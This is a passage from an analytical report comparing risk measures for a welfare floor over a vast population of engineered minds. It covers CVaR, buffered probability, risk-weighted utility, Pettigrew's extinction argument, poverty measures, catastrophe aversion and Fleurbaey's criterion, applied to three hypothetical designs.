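The lower bound implies that CVaR is infinite whenever the expectation is. For a Pareto distribution with smallest value θ and tail index α above 1, CVaR is α/(α − 1) times the value-at-risk. This factor is 2 for an index of 2 and 11 for an index of 1.1, and it grows without limit as the index approaches 1. If there is a physical maximum, CVaR is finite but, like the mean, depends on the maximum assumed. With an index of 0.5 and θ equal to 1, the CVaR at 1% is about 200 million if the maximum is 10¹², and about 200 billion if it is 10¹⁸. The value-at-risk is 10,000 in both cases.

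Some risk managers count this stability in favour of value-at-risk. Sarykalin and colleagues note that value-at-risk ignores the part of the distribution that people can estimate only poorly, and that CVaR can perform worse on new data if the model of the tail is wrong. Their example in favour of CVaR is an investor who sells options without holding anything to cover them, which creates a very small chance of an extremely high loss that value-at-risk may miss altogether. A plan with a trillion minds running on the same code is much more like the uncovered options, so the parties are better off with a measure that depends on a doubtful estimate of the tail than with one that leaves the tail out, provided they also agree on the assumed maximum.

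### CVaR as an allowance for wrong probabilities

There is another way to read a CVaR limit, which may appeal to a party that does not trust the builders' probabilities. Let p(ω) be the stated probability of each future ω. Then

CVaR_β(S) = max over q of Σ q(ω) S(ω)

where q is any set of probabilities that add up to 1, with each q(ω) between zero and p(ω)/β. In other words, CVaR is the highest expected suffering that is possible if the builders may have understated the probability of any future by a factor of up to 1/β. To reach this maximum, one raises the probability of the worst future as far as the rule allows, then the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. The futures that end up with any probability are the worst fraction β of the original list.

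With β at 1%, the allowed factor is 100. This raises the probability of the fault in design B from 10⁻³ to 0.1 and that of the fault in design C from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, so both designs have 100,000 expected victims. With β at 10⁻⁴, the factor is 10,000. B's fault becomes certain, which caps its expected victims at a million, while the probability of C's fault rises to 10⁻⁵, which gives 10 million.

But the allowance applies to the probability of a whole future, so it protects less well against some errors than it seems to. Suppose the risk to each mind in design A is really 10⁻⁷, not 10⁻⁹. The expected number of victims is then 100,000. The CVaR calculated from the stated model is still 1,084, because under that model a future with 100,000 victims is so improbable that multiplying its probability by 100 makes no practical difference. The remedy is to include uncertainty about the rate in the model.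 If there is a 1% chance that the rate is 10⁻⁷ and a 99% chance that it is 10⁻⁹, the expected number of victims is only 1,990, but the CVaR at 1% is about 100,000, the same as for designs B and C. Multiplying probabilities also does not help with a fault that nobody has thought of, because its probability in the model is zero.

### Buffered probability

Some people will find it more natural to negotiate over a probability than an average. Buffered probability of exceedance, which Rockafellar and Royset introduced for engineering, lets them do so while still accounting for severity. For a chosen level x, it is the tail fraction at which CVaR equals x. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) argues that the probability of exceeding a level is the inverse of value-at-risk, so if CVaR improves on value-at-risk, the inverse of CVaR may improve on that probability.

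At a level of 10,000 victims, design B has a buffered probability of 10%, because its CVaR is 1,000/β for β of at least 10⁻³, which equals 10,000 when β is 10%. The ordinary probability of more than 10,000 victims is only 0.1%. If the fault hit two million minds instead of one million, the buffered probability would double to 20%, but the ordinary probability would stay the same. Design C also has a buffered probability of 10% at 10,000 victims. At two million victims, its buffered probability is 0.05%, whereas design B can never reach that level.

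*Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) notes that a limit on buffered probability is equivalent to a limit on CVaR, though minimising one can produce a different design from minimising the other. The advantage of buffered probability is that it states the limit as a probability. The paper also describes it as the probability of failure plus a probability of near-failure. That description suits a bridge, where stress varies smoothly and many outcomes come close to the limit. In design B, however, 9.9 of the 10 percentage points come from futures in which nobody suffers, so a party that heard "10%" could easily overestimate the chance of suffering.

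*Buffered environmental contours* (2019) also lists practical advantages, including that standard optimisation methods work directly on the buffered version. Nemirovski and Shapiro's convex replacement for a chance constraint is a limit on buffered probability. At a level of one victim, the buffered probability equals E[K] whenever E[K] is at most 1, which is why that replacement turned the any-mind limit into a cap on expected victims.

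### Do worse futures deserve extra weight?

The parties could adopt a CVaR limit as a practical safeguard without taking a view on whether a unit of suffering matters more in a worse future. But a suffering-focused party may want a principled reason for giving the worst futures extra weight. Föllmer and Weber (2015) point out in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that the mathematics of risk measures is closely linked to the theory of preferences under risk. The best-known philosophical theory of this kind is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility.

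In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) explains the idea with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from each new species. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve. At another, she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The expected number is higher at the second reserve, at 50, but it seems rational to prefer the certain 49.

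Buchak's theory allows this. It ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, and calculates

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

where Pₖ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one ranked k. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each possible improvement. The risk function r sets how much a chance of improvement counts. It never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p^1.5, a 50% chance of improvement counts as only 35%, and Sheila values the risky reserve at about 35 species.

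CVaR corresponds to a risk function r that is zero until p reaches 1 − β and then rises linearly to 1. If utility is −S, the risk-weighted expected utility is −CVaR. Pettigrew requires r to be strictly increasing, so in that version the permitted functions can approach CVaR but not reach it.

The comparison shows that the usual tail fractions imply an extreme attitude to risk. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. A CVaR with β at 60% has exactly that ratio, while one with β at 1% gives the better half no weight. Moderate risk functions hardly change the verdict on the three designs. With r(p) = p^1.5, designs B and C each have about 1,500 risk-weighted expected victims, compared with 100,000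 under CVaR at 1%, and design A has slightly more than 1,000. A 1% tail fraction is therefore difficult to defend as a reasonable attitude to risk in Buchak's sense, but easier to defend as an allowance for builders' errors.

#### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew argues that even moderate risk-aversion can have an alarming result. Suppose a donor can fund work to reduce the risk of human extinction, fund work towards a peaceful end to humanity, or do nothing. There are four possible futures, and one unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure. The last column gives the weight of each future when r(p) = p^1.5.

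| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Each donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. The donation against extinction has an expected value about a billion units higher than doing nothing, because a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one. After risk-weighting, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one, so the best option is to hasten extinction.

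Most of this reversal comes from discounting the best future, whose weight falls by a factor of about 300, while the weight of the worst future rises by only half. A different risk function could increase the worst future's weight much more without causing the reversal. For example, an equal mixture of expected value and CVaR at 10% multiplies the weight of the worst future by 5.5 and halves the weight of the best. The best future would still have about nine times the weight of the worst, and the donation against extinction would still be the best choice.

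Pettigrew tests the argument against other assumptions. With r(p) = p^1.5, the result holds for any initial probability of extinction. It fails if art, science and similar achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. It also fails fairly soon if the donations improve whatever future there is. Including artificial minds does not weaken the argument, since a long future could hold more of them in misery as well as in bliss, and it strengthens the case for extinction if the extinction scenario contains none. Pettigrew takes no position on whether people should accept the conclusion or reject the moral assumptions behind it.

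A suffering-focused party might welcome this argument, but accepting a CVaR limit does not commit anyone to it. The limit rules out some plans, and the growth-oriented party can choose freely among the rest, giving full weight to the flourishing minds each plan would create. If the parties instead ranked all plans by CVaR, flourishing outside the tail would not affect the ranking.

#### Whose attitude to risk?

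The argument so far applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone, using a principle that Buchak proposed for choices made on another person's behalf. Buchak says that if we do not know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. Pettigrew's weaker version gives extra weight to more risk-averse people. For example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to go on, but cannot consult them. If five would accept the danger and three would rather turn back, Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. On this view, choices that affect future people should be risk-averse, because many of those people probably will be.

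Mogensen objects that this principle fails when the population is not fixed. He starts from the Allais paradox, a pattern in people's preferences. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Buchak's theory can accommodate both preferences, which expected utility theory cannot easily do.

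Suppose that Afryea and Beom-seok both have these preferences. The first policy gives Afryea the certain million and Beom-seok the 10% chance of five million. The second gives Afryea the gamble and Beom-seok the 11% chance of one million. Both people prefer the first policy. But in Mogensen's lottery, the two policies pay out the same pair of amounts whichever ticket comes up, and differ only in who gets which. Anyone who adds up welfare in each future and then applies a risk function will be indifferent between them. Respecting people's attitudes to risk therefore seems to require working out each person's risk-weighted prospects before combining them across people.

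This method needs a welfare level for each person in every future, but Mogensen argues that people have no welfare level in futures where they do not exist. One could instead rank each possible population by its members' prospects, given that it exists, and then apply the risk function to the populations. Mogensen shows that this can wrongly lower a gamble's score when a person with a life worth living is added to one future. In his example, which uses r(p) = p², the score falls from 6.67 to 4.56. The addition happens to give two futures the same population, so the method treats them as a single event and applies the risk function twice.

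Pettigrew replies that we need to justify to others only our choice of risk function, not every decision we make with it. Mogensen finds this implausible when the people affected all prefer a different option. His objection has considerable force for a welfare floor, because hardly any of the minds in question are certain to exist. It undermines one defence of a small β, that the created minds would want their makers to be cautious. It does not count against CVaR itself, because the parties can calculate that from S without asking about anyone's attitude to risk.

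#### Avoiding suffering and avoiding risk

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject Pettigrew's argument at several points. They doubt that we have much reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. They think a duty to avoid significant risks of harm without consent explains the climbers' case more naturally. It also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how risk-averse the patient is. Some suffering-focused parties hold similar consent-based views.

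They also point out that our choices can determine which attitudes to risk future people have. Imagine parents who can raise a child in a quiet suburb, where the child would become risk-averse, or in a hectic city, where a different child would become risk-seeking. Either child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but the suburb is slightly more pleasant. If the parents judge each option by the attitudes of the child it would produce, they should choose the city, because its child would find the same gamble more attractive. Engineers could exploit this much more directly if a floor depended on the created minds' own attitudes to risk. The growth-oriented party could then loosen the floor by designing minds that enjoy gambling.

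Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even a very risk-averse person need not work for extinction. For any given reduction in the probability of a long miserable future, it is better to shift that probability to happy or middling futures than to extinction. They suggest working directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism. Attempts to cause extinction would probably involve war or other violence, which could make a miserable future more likely. They leave open whether early extinction would be better than late extinction if those were the only options. A welfare floor is meant to provide the direct protection they prefer, but it works only if the parties can enforce it.

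Their last example separates concern about risk from concern about suffering. There is a 30% chance that civilisations on two planets will all become dystopias and a 70% chance that they will all become utopias. Humanity can go extinct now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of allowing it to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², going extinct now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might remove a gamble that is unacceptable under the theory. Waiting scores lower because the chance of an empty planet reduces the weight of the best outcome more than the weight of the worst.

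A limit on the CVaR of S cannot produce this reversal. Utopia and an empty planet both contain no suffering, so in this example waiting reduces suffering in some futures and increases it in none. CVaR is monotonic, so waiting cannot raise it. With β at 30%, waiting lowers CVaR from 100 to 50. But with β at 1%, CVaR is 100 either way, because the probability of dystopia stays far above 1%, and the limit would give humanity no reason to wait.

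## Worst-off minds, worst futures and correlated failures

So far, this report has used CVaR to average over the worst futures. The same formula can also average over the worst-off minds within a single future, so "the worst 1%" can mean either futures or minds.

### Averaging over the worst-off minds

Machine-learning researchers already use CVaR within a population. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, consider programs that classify people, such as job applicants, and make more mistakes about some groups than others. Standard training minimises the average loss over everybody, which can be low even when a program makes many mistakes about a small group. Williamson and Menon instead calculate the average loss for each group and minimise the CVaR of those averages. With ten equally large groups and a tail fraction of 20%, the CVaR is the average loss of the two groups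 with the highest losses.

Changing the tail fraction moves the measure between two ideas of justice. If the fraction is 100% and the groups have equal weight, the measure is the plain average, as in Harsanyi's thought experiment about choosing a society without knowing one's place in it. As the fraction approaches zero, only the worst-served group counts, as in John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. In tests on one artificial and one real data set, putting more weight on the worst-served group made the program fairer but less accurate.

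The effect of a welfare floor depends heavily on what counts as a group. If each group is a settlement of a billion minds, a thousand tormented minds barely change its average welfare. Treating every mind as its own group avoids this problem.

*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* applies the same approach to public policy. It uses data on 3,010 young American men to study who should get college subsidies if the budget covers at most half of them. A planner who maximises average log wages subsidises 83% of the Black men and 40% of the others. A planner who maximises the average for the worst-off quarter subsidises 99.9% of the Black men and 35% of the others. The second policy lowers wages by about 7% on average but raises them by about 19% for the worst-off quarter. In a second data set, on job training, the planner's attitude to risk makes no difference.

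Both papers use measures that depend only on the distribution of welfare. This property, called law invariance, is a basic form of impartiality, but it means the measures don't reflect how many minds there are. A billion minds and a trillion minds get the same value if their welfare is distributed in the same proportions.

### How growth dilutes a measure

Suppose a population grows from a billion minds to a trillion, while the number below a welfare threshold of −10 grows from a million to 100 million. Every mind below the threshold has a welfare of −20, and every other mind has a welfare of +5.

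| | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Minds | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| Victim count, K | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Total depth, D | 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| Number of minds in the worst-off 1% | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| Share of the worst-off 1% below the threshold | 10% | 1% |
| Average welfare of the worst-off 1% | 2.5 | 4.75 |

The larger population has a hundred times as many victims, but its worst-off 1% are better off on average because they include nearly ten billion happy minds. A floor that required an average of at least 4 for the worst-off 1% would reject the smaller population and accept the larger one. The growth-oriented party could meet this floor without helping anyone, by adding enough happy minds to the original population.

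Adding happy minds dilutes any measure that is a share or an average over a fixed fraction of minds, such as the proportion of minds below the threshold, average suffering per mind, or CVaR over minds. A cap on each mind's own risk has the same weakness, and so does a cap on expected victims expressed as a rate. K, D and S are totals, so adding happy minds does not reduce them, their expectations, their CVaR over futures, or the probability that K exceeds a fixed number.

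The parties could instead average over a fixed number of minds, such as the ten million worst off. In the example, victims rise from 10% to 100% of this group, so the average reflects the harm. But once the whole group is below the threshold, more victims at the same depth don't change the average. A measure based only on the single worst-off mind has this problem from the start, since that mind's welfare is −20 in both populations.

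The growth-oriented party could defend a diluted measure by arguing that someone who expected to be a random member of the population would prefer the larger population, where the chance of being a victim is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. But this argument assumes that the person would exist in either case. The 99 million additional victims exist only because the population grew, and a suffering-focused party will not think that the happiness of other minds makes up for their torment.

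### Lessons from measuring poverty

Economists who measure poverty have faced a similar choice about what to count. Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, introduced a family of measures that many others have since used and extended. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010), in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, review 25 years of this work. The formula is

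Pₐ = (1/N) Σ ((z − xᵢ)/z)ᵃ

where N is the population, z is the poverty line, and the sum runs over people whose income xᵢ is below the line. The exponent a sets how much depth matters. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains the main cases:

- If a is 0, everyone below the line counts as 1, and the result is the headcount ratio, the share of people who are poor.
- If a is 1, the result is the poverty gap, which averages how far people fall short of the line as a fraction of it.
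- If a is 2, the result is the squared gap, which gives more weight to larger shortfalls.

As a becomes very large, the measure puts more and more emphasis on the very poorest.

For a welfare floor, the parties should not divide by N, because that would dilute every measure in the family. They should also not divide by z, since a threshold of −10 on a welfare scale is not a natural unit the way a poverty line is. The headcount then becomes K, the poverty gap becomes D, and the squared gap becomes the sum of squared depths.

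In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen objected that a headcount of the poor rewards helping the people nearest the poverty line and ignores how poor the others are. The same objection applies to K. Suppose 100 minds are one unit below the threshold and one mind is 100 units below it. Engineers can raise welfare by 100 units in total, enough to bring either the 100 minds or the single mind up to the threshold.

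| | K | D | Sum of squared depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 101 | 200 | 10,100 |
| After helping the 100 minds nearest the threshold | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| After helping the worst-off mind | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A builder who wanted to reduce K would help the 100 minds. D falls equally whether the builder helps them or the mind in the worst torment, and only the sum of squared depths favors helping the latter. Making that mind worse off can even reduce K. If engineers took one unit of welfare from it to lift a mind at −11 to the threshold, K would fall from 101 to 100, D would stay at 200, and the sum of squared depths would rise to 10,300.

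Squaring makes the result depend heavily on the most extreme depths, which are probably the hardest to measure. If engineers underestimate a mind's depth by half, they underestimate its contribution by three quarters. Squaring still allows some trade-offs between the number of minds and their depth, since a million minds one unit below the threshold count as much as one mind 1,000 units below. But D allows them much more readily, so a party that cares mainly about the worst torment should prefer the squared version.

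### The three designs side by side

Designs A, B and C score the same on measures of depth because their victims all fall equally far below the threshold. The table lists the figures from the three kinds of limit and adds a tail average over minds.

| Measure | Design A | Design B | Design C | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected victims, E[K] | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| Probability of any victim | almost 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | C |
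| CVaR of K over the worst 1% of futures | about 1,084 | 100,000 | 100,000 | A |
| CVaR of K over the worst 10⁻⁶ of futures | about 1,160 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | A |
| Expected share of the worst-off 1% of minds below the threshold | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | C |

The worst-off 1% of a trillion minds is ten billion minds. In design A, about 1,000 of them are victims, a share of 10⁻⁷. In design B, a million are victims with probability 10⁻³, which gives the same expected share. In design C, all trillion minds are victims with probability 10⁻⁹, but only ten billion of them count towards the measure, so the expected share is 10⁻⁹. C therefore appears a hundred times safer than A or B. A party that asked for protection of "the worst-off 1%" and got this measure would be steering builders towards the design that risks making every mind a victim.

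### Is one large disaster worse than many small ones?

The parties have to decide whether the same expected number of victims is worse if the victims come all at once. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define one distribution of deaths as more catastrophic than another if it has the same mean but is more spread out, meaning that the expected value of any concave function of the number of deaths is no higher. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less catastrophic distribution. If we count victims instead of deaths, design C is more catastrophic than either A or B. Design B is more catastrophic than A for practical purposes, but not strictly, because more than a million minds in A have an extremely small chance of failing independently.

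This definition explains the pattern in the table. The more catastrophic of two designs has an equal or higher CVaR of K over futures at every tail fraction, and an equal or lower probability of any victim. A party that chooses between the any-mind limit and a CVaR limit therefore takes a position on catastrophe aversion, perhaps without noticing.

Intuitions about this vary with the case. Rheinberger and Treich describe the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of three environmental problems, each of which causes 200 expected deaths. One is certain to kill 200 people, one has an even chance of killing 400, and one has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would give priority to the last, because losing most of a country does much more harm to society beyond the deaths themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one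 of four aircraft is defective, but not which. Each person's risk is the same however they divide themselves, but if they fly together, there is almost no chance that some will be left to grieve for the others.

Both examples depend on what happens to the survivors, which also matters for engineered minds. If 1,000 minds in design A fall into torment, a trillion others could notice and help. If the fault in design C occurs, it affects every mind in the population, so the torment might last much longer. That is a good reason to fear shared faults, but the parties could account for it directly by counting duration in S.

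#### Equal risks and catastrophes

Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with sharing risk equally when people's risks are independent. Suppose two minds' risks add up to 20%. If one mind bears all the risk, there is a 20% chance of one victim and no chance of two. If each bears 10%, there is an 18% chance of one victim and a 1% chance of two. The expected number of victims is 0.2 in both cases, but catastrophe aversion favors the unequal division because it rules out two victims. The chance that both minds become victims is the product of their risks, which for a fixed total is largest when the risks are equal.

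The conflict is quite small for a large population with tiny independent risks. The most unequal version of design A would doom 1,000 known minds and make all the others safe. K would always be 1,000, so its CVaR at 1% would fall from about 1,084 to 1,000, and few people would sacrifice 1,000 identified minds for that reduction.

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends the result to interdependent risks. It shows that moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one makes the distribution more catastrophic exactly when the correlation afterwards is above a critical level. In one example, two people have independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so both die with probability 1/8. A transfer equalises their risks at 3/8. The chance that both die then falls to zero if the deaths never coincide, which makes the situation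 less catastrophic, but rises to 3/8 if they always coincide.

One of their illustrations closely resembles the case of engineered minds. A better navigation system for cars could make accident risks more equal by evening out differences in driving skill, but a software bug might crash the system in every car on the same day. Giving every mind the same well-tested code would likewise equalise their risks while linking their failures. Because the risks would be equal, the growth-oriented party could truthfully advertise design C as perfectly fair to each mind.

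With more than two people, pairwise correlations do not determine how catastrophic a situation is. Bernard and colleagues give a three-person case in which every pair is uncorrelated both before and after a transfer that equalises two of the risks. The variance of the number of deaths rises, as Keeney's result would suggest, but the chance that all three die falls from 1/8 to zero, so the distribution is not more catastrophic by their definition.

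Pairwise correlations can also be misleadingly small. In design B, if the fault is equally likely to hit any batch, two minds chosen at random have a correlation of about one in a million. A builder might report that the minds are almost uncorrelated, even though the fault would put a million of them in torment at once.

#### What people prefer in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that asked people to make risky choices about other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In a study of the London Underground, for example, 20% of 222 people agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

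Some of these results may have little to do with catastrophes. In one study, subjects had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. All but one of the 53 subjects chose equal risks. That option is technically more catastrophic because the number of deaths varies more, but the difference is too small to notice (a standard deviation of 3.00 instead of 2.96). When asked which option was fairer, subjects almost always named the one they had chosen.

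Other studies did find catastrophe aversion, one for nuclear accidents and another, strongly, among 22 senior French officials, who may have had their own responsibilities in mind. Wording also affects people's choices. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% of subjects preferred the certain option when the question described lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when it described deaths.

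The review suggests that people may become numb to large numbers, so that 1,000 deaths seem less than ten times as bad as 100. If that is the explanation, the surveys reflect a limit of human feeling rather than a considered view about catastrophes. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and all the choices were hypothetical. The studies are weak evidence about how to treat a trillion minds in torment, but they make it hard for a suffering-focused party to claim that everyone shares its fear of large disasters.

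Some regulators have adopted catastrophe aversion anyway. Rheinberger and Treich describe diagrams, used in several European countries, that plot on logarithmic scales how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Regulators draw a line on the diagram and treat risks above it as intolerable. If the permitted frequency falls more than tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, the rule is catastrophe averse. The earlier ladder of limits for a welfare floor is catastrophe averse in this sense, since its limits fall a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in victims. Rheinberger and Treich object that such criteria lack a good theoretical basis.

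### Unequal outcomes within a future

Shared disasters are also more equal, which is a respectable moral reason to prefer them. *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens, 2014) shows how this reason competes with catastrophe aversion. Suppose there are three people and three equally likely states, and utility is 1 for a healthy person and 0 for a dead one. With correlated risk, everyone dies in one state and no one dies in the other two. With anti-correlated risk, exactly one person dies in each state, a different person each time. With focused risk, the same one person dies in every state. Average expected utility is 2/3 in all three cases.

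Bovens represents dislike of uneven distributions by averaging the square roots of the utilities and squaring the result. Three equal utilities of 2/3 then give 2/3, while 0, 1 and 1 give 4/9. The ranking depends on where we apply this formula.

| Concern | Correlated | Anti-correlated | Focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophes | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reducing unequal outcomes | 2/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
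| Reducing unequal expectations | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Reducing individual risk | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |

We address the concern about catastrophes by averaging across the people in each state and then applying the formula across states. We address the concern about unequal outcomes by applying the formula across the people within each state and then averaging across states. The last two rows start from each person's own prospects. Bovens does not think one concern is always right. Avoiding catastrophes may matter more when the worst outcome is death, and avoiding unequal outcomes may matter more when it is financial ruin.

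*Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* has an even simpler example of how an average can hide inequality. Under one policy, a fair coin toss decides which of two groups gets everything. Under another, each group gets half for certain. The average across groups is the same under both policies however the coin lands, so a planner who averages the groups first cannot see that the coin toss always leaves one group with nothing.

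Design A is similar to anti-correlated risk, since about 1,000 minds suffer in practically every future while the rest of a trillion flourish. It resembles Omelas, but with many more victims. In design C, no future contains both suffering and flourishing minds. Someone who mainly objects to happiness coexisting with torment might therefore prefer C, whereas someone who wants to avoid vast amounts of torment would prefer A.

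### Fleurbaey's way of combining inequality and risk

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a single criterion that takes account of both inequality and risk. For each future, we find the level of welfare that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Economists call this the equally distributed equivalent. Fleurbaey's criterion is its expected value:

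Σ p(ω) e(ω), where e = φ⁻¹((1/n) Σ φ(uᵢ))

Here n is the number of minds and uᵢ is the welfare of mind i in future ω. This formula for e is one standard example. If φ is a straight line, e is average welfare. If φ is concave, such as a square root, inequality makes e lower than the average.

The argument for the criterion uses three principles. If one plan leads to a better distribution than another in every future, it is the better plan. If neither of two plans involves risk and one gives everyone more welfare, that plan is better. And if everyone has the same welfare in each future, we should judge plans by the expected welfare that everyone shares. The proof replaces the distribution in each future with its equally distributed equivalent, which doesn't change how good the plan is. Everyone is then equally well off in every future, so the last principle requires us to compare expected values.

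Each of the main alternatives violates one of these principles or ignores inequality. Adding up welfare satisfies all three but ignores how welfare is distributed. Another approach applies inequality aversion to people's expected welfare, but Fleurbaey objects that a change in climate could then count as harmless if everyone had a fair chance of gaining from it, even though every possible result was a worse distribution. A third approach adds up φ(uᵢ) in each future and takes the expectation, which makes society more cautious than its members even when they all share the same fate.

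Fleurbaey's criterion is averse to inequality within a future but neutral about risk across futures, so it ranks a shared disaster as less bad than separate deaths with the same expected toll. Suppose a hazard threatens two people and causes one expected death. With a square root for φ, and utilities of 1 for life and 0 for death, the expected loss is 0.75 if the hazard is certain to kill exactly one of them, 0.625 if it kills each independently with probability 1/2, and 0.5 if it kills both with probability 1/2 and otherwise neither. Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may well kill nobody. He thinks catastrophe avoidance seems attractive only because a catastrophe might endanger later generations, and his model already includes them in the population.

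To apply the criterion to the three designs, we give each victim a welfare of 0 and every other mind a welfare of 1. Let φ(u) = uᵃ, where a smaller exponent means stronger aversion to inequality. The table shows how far each design's score falls below the maximum of 1.

| Exponent a | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no inequality aversion) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
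| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| approaching 0 | almost 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

With no inequality aversion, the shortfall is the expected number of victims divided by the population. As inequality aversion increases without limit, the shortfall approaches the probability that there is at least one victim. The expectation limit and the any-mind limit therefore correspond to opposite ends of Fleurbaey's family, at least when every victim is equally badly off. This gives the any-mind limit a more principled defence than it had before, but the defence assumes that only the worst-off mind in each future matters, and most suffering-focused parties also care about the number of victims.

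#### Why unaffected minds can change the verdict

Under Fleurbaey's criterion, the value of a risk to some people can depend on the welfare of others whom it does not affect, an awkward feature that he discusses at length. Suppose Ann can keep a welfare of 2 or accept a gamble that is equally likely to give her 4.5 or 0.5, and Bob's welfare stays the same either way. One version of the criterion gives the worse-off person in each future a weight of 2/3 and the better-off person a weight of 1/3. If Bob is at 2, the gamble lowers the score from 2 to about 1.92, so Ann should refuse it. If Bob is at 5, the gamble raises the score from 3 to about 3.33, so she should accept it.

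Bob could be someone who died long ago. To keep the dead from affecting present choices, we could require that when a group shares a risk equally and no one else is affected, the risk be judged only by that group's expected welfare. But Fleurbaey proves that this requirement, combined with the principle about plans that are better in every future, leads back to a weighted sum of expected welfare and leaves no room for inequality aversion. He calls this result a serious challenge.

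His replies are reasonable but don't remove the difficulty. He points out that people do worry about leaving their descendants worse off than their ancestors were, and that avoiding this is a common idea of sustainability. He adds that evaluators could leave out past generations, though their evaluations would then be less consistent over time, and that few real decisions affect only future generations.

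A welfare floor would face this difficulty whenever the growth-oriented party opened a new settlement. The risk permitted there could depend on how well minds were doing in settlements that had no contact with it. The formula also averages over the whole population, which would bring back dilution. A limit on D or on the sum of squared depths avoids both problems, because each mind adds to these totals according to its own depth alone. The parties can then use the exponent to give extra weight to the worst-off minds and CVaR to give extra weight to the worst futures, without letting happy minds elsewhere offset any of the suffering.

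## How a growth-oriented party would meet each limit at least cost

Resources used for safety can't be used for growth, so a growth-oriented party will look for the plan that complies with the floor using the fewest resources. A suffering-focused party should therefore work out which risks that plan would leave in place before agreeing to a limit.

### Three hazards

Suppose a plan has three hazards, and no two of them can occur in the same future. Engineers can remove each one completely, at a cost measured in arbitrary units.

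| Hazard | Probability | Victims | Expected victims | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5% | 10³ | 5 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.4% | 10⁴ | 40 | 2 |
| Large | 0.1% | 10⁹ | 1,000,000 | 20 |

The probability of any victim is 1%, and the expected number of victims is 1,000,045. The cheapest way to comply depends on the limit:

| Limit | Hazards removed | Cost | Expected victims left |
|---|---|---|---|
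| Probability of any victim at most 0.1% | Small and medium | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| At most 100 expected victims | Large | 20 | 45 |
| CVaR of K over the worst 1% at most 10,000 | Large | 20 | 45 |

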